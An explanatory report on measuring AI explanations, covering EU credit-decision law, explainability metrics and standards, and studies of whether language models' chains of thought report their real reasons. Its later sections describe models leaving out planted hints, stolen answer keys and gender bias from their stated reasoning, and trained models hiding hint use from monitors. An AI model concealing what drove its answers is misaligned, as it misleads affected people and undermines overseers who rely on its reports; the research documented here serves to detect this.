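The online retailer could decide what its explanations should achieve, but a lender in the European Union has less freedom because the law specifies what certain explanations are for and whom they should help. In GQM terms, legislators and judges have supplied a goal and a viewpoint, but lenders, regulators and researchers have to find the metrics, because the law does not specify how to measure whether the explanations succeed.

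### Who may ask for an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, with detailed duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The invented bank's loan model would therefore be high-risk, while the retailer's fraud model would fall under the exception.

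| Rule | Who receives the information | Who provides it | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The provider, meaning the company that develops or markets it | What the deployer needs to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
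| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person whose data an organisation processes | The controller, meaning the organisation responsible for the processing | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |

Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. They go to the bank and may help the loan officer, but the refused applicant has no right to them.

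Article 86 of the AI Act gives a bank customer the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so she has to check the GDPR first.

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant whose loan officer really weighs each case may fall outside the GDPR right and have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output.

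Both AI Act articles were due to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit assessment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 13. It may not directly cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but a lender could argue that nobody can invoke a right that depends on high-risk status until the high-risk rules apply. The GDPR right is available throughout.

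### What the Court decided in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. An Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough about the assessment. When she tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

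According to the judgment, she may require the agency to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and she must be able to understand from it which of her data the agency used. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

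Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency must meet the standard even if its calculations are complicated. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

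A formula that the agency used would get a perfect score for faithfulness, since it is the model, but the Court considers it insufficient as an explanation. Faithfulness is still necessary, because the agency must explain what it actually did.

The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court said only that a national court may accept such an explanation. It did not say how many variations the agency should show or how large they should be.

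### From the judgment to metrics

The judgment's reasoning provides most of the content for a GQM goal template, although the judgment contains no GQM model. The goal would be to evaluate (purpose) the explanation of an automated credit assessment (object) with respect to how well it enables the person assessed to understand and contest the use of her data (quality focus), from her viewpoint (viewpoint), in the reply to her request for information (context).

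In the table, the second column gives the Court's position. The wording of the questions and all the metrics are additions to the judgment.

| Question | Basis in the judgment | Candidate metric, not from the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Which of my data did the agency use? | The person must be able to understand this | Share of the data used that readers can name afterwards |
| Is this how the agency really reached the result? | The agency must explain what it actually applied | Share of the explanation's statements that hold when a tester reruns the system |
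| Can I understand the explanation? | It must be concise and intelligible | Share of readers who answer factual questions about it correctly within five minutes |
| Would different data have changed the result? | A national court may accept this as sufficient | Share of stated variations that give the stated result |
| Can I contest the decision? | This is the purpose of the right | Share of readers who spot a wrong record and can say whether it mattered |

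The last metric needs an experiment. Suppose the agency gives 100 volunteers an invented credit history and an explanation of a refusal. The explanation mentions a missed payment, although the history shows the person paid the bill on time. Seventy volunteers notice the mistake, but only 40 can tell from the explanation that correcting it would have reversed the refusal. If the agency had decided beforehand that at least 60 volunteers must do both, its explanation fails.

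People also need different counterfactuals to contest a decision than to plan a new application. In the loan example, a suggestion counted as usable only if the applicant could carry it out. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a metric of that kind would count "without the missed payment, you would have been accepted" as unusable. But an applicant who never missed the payment needs that information to contest the decision.

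Such an average is not enough to settle an individual case, because the right belongs to each person. If an explanation works for 95 readers out of 100, the other five may still be entitled to a better one. The agency can use the metrics to improve its standard letter, or an authority can use them to decide which lenders to examine first.

### Five requirements for a metric

In 2022, Francesco Sovrano, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, and several co-authors asked what a metric would need in order to help organisations comply with the AI Act. They arrived at five requirements:

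- **Risk-focused:** it measures how far explanations let someone assess the risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected.
- **Model-agnostic:** it works for every kind of AI that the law covers.
- **Goal-aware:** it adapts to the needs of different recipients and to all the high-risk uses.
- **Intelligible:** people can understand how it produces its result.
- **Accessible:** its details are not secret, and competitors can afford to use it.

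None of the existing metrics examined seemed to meet all five requirements. The third, goal-awareness, is the closest to GQM, since a metric can only be goal-aware if someone has stated whose goal it serves.

The group worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which differs from the final Act. As the group pointed out, the proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation, so the group's analysis concentrates on recipients such as providers, authorities and "users", the proposal's word for deployers. An annex to the proposal listed the AI techniques it covered, but the final Act replaced that list with a general definition. A metric still has to work for many kinds of AI, but evaluators can no longer check it against the list.

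The requirement of accessibility also creates a problem. The group rightly notes that studies with human participants are expensive and hard to repeat exactly, but the Court requires an explanation that the person can understand, and a computed score is at best indirect evidence of that.

### How the Degree of Explainability works

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose a computed score called the Degree of Explainability (DoX). They start from a theory by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. They infer that a text can explain more if it answers more basic questions about the things that matter. A program computes the score in five steps:

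1. An evaluator lists the aspects that need explaining, such as "the refusal" and "missed payments".
2. The program combines each aspect with basic question types. Sovrano and Vitali (2022), in *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability*, list eight simple ones (what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why) and 17 longer ones, such as "what is the reason?" and "except when?".
3. The program splits the text into single clauses and discards those that repeat others.
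4. A language model converts each question and clause into a list of numbers. The closeness of the two lists gives the clause a pertinence score from 0 to 1 for that question. The program ignores scores below 0.15.
5. The program adds up the remaining scores:

score for a question type = sum of the pertinence scores for all aspects ÷ number of aspects

average DoX = sum of the scores for all question types ÷ number of question types

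For example, the program might score a short letter on the two aspects above, using only the questions "why" and "what". For "why", the clauses about the refusal score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a clause about missed payments scores 0.5. The program drops the 0.1, which leaves a total of 0.9 for the refusal, so the score for "why" is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7. If the totals for "what" are 0.8 and 0.2, its score is 0.5, and the average DoX is 0.6.

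Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on two systems. One assesses loan applications and shows which factors an applicant would have to change. The other predicts heart disease and shows how much each factor contributed. In the first experiment, they compared each system's page with a version without the explanation. In the second, they compared the full page with the same page plus dozens of web pages on credit or heart disease. They used two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

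| Change to the text | Average DoX, MiniLM | Average DoX, Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loan system: explanation added | 0.46 → 1.52 | 0.23 → 0.86 |
| Heart system: explanation added | 0.53 → 1.49 | 0.27 → 0.84 |
| Loan system: web pages added | 1.19 → 18.75 | 0.72 → 12.86 |
| Heart system: web pages added | 0.21 → 21.59 | 0.16 → 17.55 |

The first two rows cannot be compared with the last two, because the second experiment used different aspects. The first experiment is also a weak test. Sovrano and Vitali took the aspects for this experiment from what the AI and its explanation were designed to cover, so removing the explanation was almost certain to lower the score. They acknowledge that this is a naive case.

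The second experiment used quiz results from two earlier user studies, with 103 participants for the loan system and 89 for the heart system. People with access to the web pages did significantly better on questions that the original page could not answer. This was to be expected, because the web pages contained the answers. The experiment compared only two levels of DoX for each system, so it cannot show that people learn more with every increase in the score.

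### Many answers and the one the person wanted

One question in the heart quiz happens to resemble the Court's. Participants had to say what cholesterol level would move the patient from medium to high risk, and they could find the answer on the original page, which had a DoX of 0.21. Adding the web pages raised that score about a hundredfold, but participants didn't need them to answer this question. The loan quiz had no question about how different data would have changed the applicant's result. Five of its seven questions were about matters the original page did not cover, such as what a credit inquiry is.

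DoX also increases with length. Suppose the lender adds a leaflet to the invented letter, with ten clauses about missed payments in general that each score 0.3 for both questions. The average DoX rises from 0.6 to 2.1, although the customer learns nothing new about her own case. A detailed description of every step in the calculation would probably score well too, although the Court has ruled out that kind of explanation.

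Even the scores for single question types can be misleading. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the loan system's explanation scored 0.87 for "when" and 0.64 for "why", although the explanation is meant to show which factors led to the refusal. The language model measures how closely a clause resembles an answer to the question, so a clause can score highly without answering it.

Sovrano and Vitali admit several of these limits. DoX assumes that the text is true, so they recommend combining it with a measure of correctness. Without one, a letter that named the wrong missed payment could score as well as an accurate letter. They also present DoX as a cheaper aid during development that cannot fully replace user studies. They know that people may care more about "why" than about other questions, but weight all types equally because any other weighting would be somewhat subjective. But equal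 weighting is also a choice, and in GQM the importance of each question should depend on the viewpoint.

They do not say what score would be enough for legal compliance, and their own results show how hard it would be to set one. In the 2022 account, which used an older version of the software, adding the explanation raised the loan system's score from 24.00 to 32.02 with the Universal Sentence Encoder. In the newer version, it raised the score from 0.23 to 0.86. A legal threshold would have to specify the software version, the language model and the list of aspects.

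DoX is more convincing as a check on coverage. An authority could list the kinds of data that a lender uses and see which ones the lender's letters never mention, without needing the average.

### A scoresheet and a set of quality gates

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) has an evaluator identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk, and then complete a form. The form records whether there is adequate information about how the system works and how well it works. For explanations of single decisions, it lists the types of question the system can answer, including the "how to be that" questions of the XAI Question Bank. The form has no total score, so a system's inability to answer "how to be that" questions remains visible even if it can answer ten other types.

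The form also includes questions about whether the explanations are reliable and what steps the developers have taken to ensure this. One suggested test is to look for two cases that had different results but share every feature given in the explanation. If a lender explains a refusal only by the applicant's income, but accepted someone with the same income, the explanation leaves out something that affected the decision.

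Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems. One was ChatGPT, used to recommend activities to visitors to a city. It could answer many types of question, but there was no evidence that its explanations reflected the real reasons for its recommendations. Another, a service robot, kept a reliable log of its decisions, but its developers had to construct the explanations by hand. An overall score might have rated the two systems as equally good.

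A tick shows that a type of answer exists, but not that a customer can understand it. Only the scoresheet's authors have used it so far. They suggest that a bank could use it to specify what a new loan system must explain, and that regulators might do the same for a whole sector.

In *MQG4AI*, Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) focus more on how developers plan and document a system. They propose quality gates, structured records of design decisions at each stage of development. They start with a requirement such as transparency, identify risks to it, and attach countermeasures to the relevant gates. To address the risk of unfaithful explanations, they add a score for the fidelity and robustness of LIME and SHAP explanations.

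This resembles GQM with risks in place of questions, and it gives an auditor a reason for each metric. The template is unfinished and written from the developer's perspective, so it suits Article 13 and the Act's rules on quality management better than Article 86.

### Standards for explainability

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an analysis that found the AI Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics easily. The paper calls for standards and proposes common definitions as a start. It defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. This definition contains most of the GQM goal template, and a standard that adopted it would require its users to name the explanation's recipient.

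International standards bodies have done some of this work. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 report, discusses the continuity, consistency and selectivity of explanations. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes stakeholders' objectives for explainability and the methods that can meet them during a system's life cycle. It can help a bank choose a type of explanation for a given objective, but it only provides guidance and does not set a threshold for a good enough result.

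European harmonised standards would have more legal weight. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Elia and colleagues note that the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers transparency, along with logging and human oversight. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it gave delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

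Even a finished standard would not determine what the applicant can demand. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, but not Article 86 or the GDPR. A bank could therefore buy a loan system that meets every harmonised standard and still send a refused applicant a letter that she cannot use to contest the decision.

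## Language models that explain their own answers

A bank could use a language model both to assess a loan application and to write the letter to the applicant. A language model is a program that produces text, so it can give a decision and the reasons for it in the same reply. Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A refused applicant who reads this text will want to know whether it gives the real reasons for the refusal.

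That question is too vague for a single metric, because people who ask it may want to know four different things.

| Question | Who might ask it | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text convincing? | The team that writes to customers | Readers' ratings, or the rise in their confidence after reading it |
| Did the stated reasons produce the answer? | An auditor | Share of cases in which the text mentions a factor known to have changed the answer |
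| Does the text help someone predict the model's other answers? | A loan officer who works with the model every day | Rise in the accuracy of predictions when the reader sees the text |
| Does the text reveal what an overseer needs to know? | The person who has to catch misconduct | Share of misconduct cases that a reader of the text detects, at a fixed rate of false alarms |

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80 per cent of trials and never cited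 gender. A reader could find these explanations convincing, but they omit a factor that changed the answer. They would lead the reader to predict the wrong choice after the swap, and an overseer checking them for discrimination would find no sign of it.

### The planted-hint test

Nobody can look up a language model's true reasons, so researchers plant one and see whether the model reports it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, this approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The test has four steps:

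1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model first chose another option and then switched to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases mentions the hint.

Some answers would have switched without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Luo and colleagues give the formula with a correction for this:

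mention rate = the smaller of 1 and (1 ÷ α) × (cases that mention the hint ÷ cases that switched to the hinted option)

Here α is the fraction of switches that the hint caused. An evaluator can estimate it from answers that switch to options the hint didn't suggest, since those switches are probably due to chance.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and its first answer is never the hinted option. After the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the two remaining options. Chance therefore accounts for about 20 switches per option, so α = (200 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.9. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 54 of the 200 cases, the uncorrected rate is 27 per cent and the corrected rate is 0.27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 per cent. The correction assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint in the 20 switches due to chance.

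The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen and colleagues used six types of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

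Young then applied the same six types to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted option. Young classified these cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords, and a panel of three language models judged the cases without a match.

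| Hint type | What the hint claims or does | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
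| Unethical information | Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option always comes first | Too few cases | Too few cases |

The choice of classifier strongly affects both the rates and the ranking of models. Sycophancy hints have the second-lowest rate by Claude's judgement but the highest by the other method, probably because its keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning does not rely on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's judgement, at 68.3 per cent, but first by the other method, at 98.9 per cent. By Claude's judgement, the models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict the rate well.

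DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as a mention. An interpretation rule such as "at least 80 per cent" therefore has no clear meaning unless it also specifies the hints and the judge.

The newest figures are much lower, with Luo and colleagues reporting corrected rates of 22.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0 per cent for Gemma-4-12B in September 2026. Their hints were casual remarks in which a user favours one option, and they counted a mention only if the explanation used the remark to support its answer. Both models are small, so these rates may not hold for the largest commercial models.

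### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the planted-hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves so many operations that any readable account has to leave most of them out. They used other methods to examine explanations that had failed the test.

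One check replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 72 per cent for one of the larger models. Another check took reasoning that the model had written after seeing a hint and attached it to the question without the hint. The hinted answer often became more likely, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning had evidently carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards.

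They also sampled many replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* replies would mention the hint. For one small model given the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent at *k* = 16. They take this as evidence that the model could report the hint but often left it out.

The first two checks provide good evidence that the reasoning matters, but they don't settle the auditor's question. In the nursing example, a chain of thought that praised the woman's problem-solving skills could help produce the answer and still hide the influence of gender. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. Either fault can harm an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

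The sampling result is weaker. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. The applicant gets only one letter, so the chance that hers mentions the hint is still 10 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava respond that chance mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the rates for two other types stayed nearly flat in the smaller models. But different starting rates could explain this pattern, because a type with a 0.2 per cent chance per reply would reach only 3 per cent after 16 replies.

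Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer yes, for example, both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. The reasoning models in the study were more faithful than the others, but not entirely faithful.

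Zaman and Srivastava accept that the planted-hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, which is also the safest way to describe the test. If a model rarely mentions the hints, readers can't rely on its explanations to disclose such influences, but the rest of what it writes may still be true and useful.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A counterfactual simulatability test asks whether an explanation of one answer helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the model will answer the second one. The predictor does this both with and without the model's explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate a normalized gain:

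normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30 per cent, which is the share of errors the explanations removed. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models, several of them among the 18, made the predictions. On average, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with normalized gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Gains varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

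Mayne and colleagues classed about 6 to 15 per cent of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

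Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28.0 to 33.2 per cent, depending on the model family, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for the models' own explanations. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points supports this, but it is small, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. An explanation can therefore be useful to the loan officer without answering the auditor's question.

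Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalized gain of about 5 per cent that could easily be due to chance. In a larger set of tests, language models making such predictions improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The models' predictions matched the people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guesses.

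The first and third questions in the table are distinct because confidence can differ from accuracy. Some participants relied on a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Luo and colleagues' study shows how far the metrics can diverge. They tested Qwen3.5-9B as is and with two attempted improvements: an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, and a removal method that deletes everything in the question that the model's explanation doesn't cite, then asks the model again.

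| Metric | Normal | With the instruction | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention rate for the hint | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Correlation between a factor's effect on answers and how often explanations cite it | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Normalized gain in prediction | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |

The instruction lowered the mention rate almost to zero while the other two scores improved. It may have stopped many hints from working, and the mention rate covers only those that still worked. The removal method gets a perfect mention rate by design, because it deletes any hint that the explanation does not cite. It changes the answer to fit the explanation, so its score of 1.000 does not show whether the model has become better at reporting its reasons. This could still be a good result for a bank, because a factor that the model has not cited can no longer affect the decision. The improvement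 in the other two scores is better evidence that the method works.

The negative gain in the first column does not contradict Mayne and colleagues' results. Luo and colleagues calculated it only for questions on which a hint had already changed the answer, where an incomplete explanation is most likely to mislead. The result was also too uncertain to rule out a gain of zero.

### What an overseer needs to know

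An overseer needs to notice certain kinds of behaviour, such as the use of a stolen answer key, but does not need a full account of every answer. Young cites research that distinguishes monitorability, which means that an overseer can notice such behaviour, from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful while leaving out the one factor the overseer is looking for.

To measure how much a model's reasoning helps a reader detect that it used a stolen key, a team could collect 100 runs in which it did and 900 in which it did not. Suppose someone who reads the reasoning flags 80 of the first group and 9 of the second, while someone who sees only the answers flags 20 and 9. Both have a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the person who reads the reasoning catches 60 more cases.

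An average over all hint types is a poor substitute for such a test, because a low average could conceal a high rate for the cases that matter most. In Young's results, models mentioned the stolen key more than twice as often as a claim about their own earlier answer. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A higher average could also conceal a low rate for important cases. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that rewarded the use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

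Which text the overseer can read also matters. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. A developer who reads the chain of thought may therefore learn about an influence that a customer who reads only the final answer would miss. Developers generally report that written reasoning is still informative enough to help with oversight, although it is not a complete record of what influenced the model.

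### Language models as judges of explanations

Having people read thousands of explanations is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge them. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 38 people with GPT-4o and Mistral, a smaller open-weight model. The judges saw an iris's measurements with a LIME feature attribution, with similar flowers, or without any explanation. They decided which of two species the iris belonged to, then rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation was. Each model did the whole task 38 times to match the number of people.

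People and language models all gave their lowest ratings when there was no explanation. However, the three judges' average ratings for LIME and for similar flowers differed significantly on every measure except understandability. The judges also differed in how accurately they named the species. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace people as judges.

Even the result for understandability does not show that people and the language model agreed closely, because the study compared averages and reported no coefficient of agreement for individual explanations. If people rate two explanations 5 and 1 and a language model rates them 1 and 5, both averages are 3, although the judges disagree completely. The researchers also chose flowers for which both methods pointed to the right species, so they could not test whether the judges would notice a misleading explanation.

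A judge that rewards plausible text cannot measure faithfulness, however closely it agrees with people. Suppose two banks send the same letter, saying that an application was refused because of missed payments. The first bank's model did use the missed payments, but the second bank's model used the applicant's postcode. A judge that reads only the letters has to give them the same score, because only the models differ. The pointing game for image heatmaps failed for a similar reason.

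The less faithful explanation can score higher. If a hiring model ranks a candidate higher because she is a woman, an explanation that gives this reason will look worse than one that cites her skills. A developer who uses the judge's scores to choose between versions of the model may then select the version whose explanations best conceal its bias.

*Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the quality of explanations as a proxy for the performance of the whole AI system. The method is intended for fields such as medical research, where nobody may know the right answer yet. In a demonstration, language models scored an explanation of a clinical trial prediction. The explanation was meant to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive. In their default role, the models gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for soundness and coherence and 3 for clarity and persuasiveness.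 As lay readers, they gave it 3 or 4 for the first two qualities and 2 or 3 for the others. This suggests that the models can recognise a style of writing. But under the definition of soundness, an argument's premises need only be "true, or plausible", and a wrong prediction can rest on plausible premises.

Language models are better suited to a narrow reading task within an experiment. In the planted-hint test, the switch in the answer is the evidence that the hint had an effect, so the judge only has to decide whether the text mentions the hint. Researchers still need to check the judge's decisions against people's labels. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but it found only 31 per cent of the mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16 per cent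 of the texts mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 84 per cent of the time. Their main findings still held when they repeated two of their checks on texts that contained no words from the hint.
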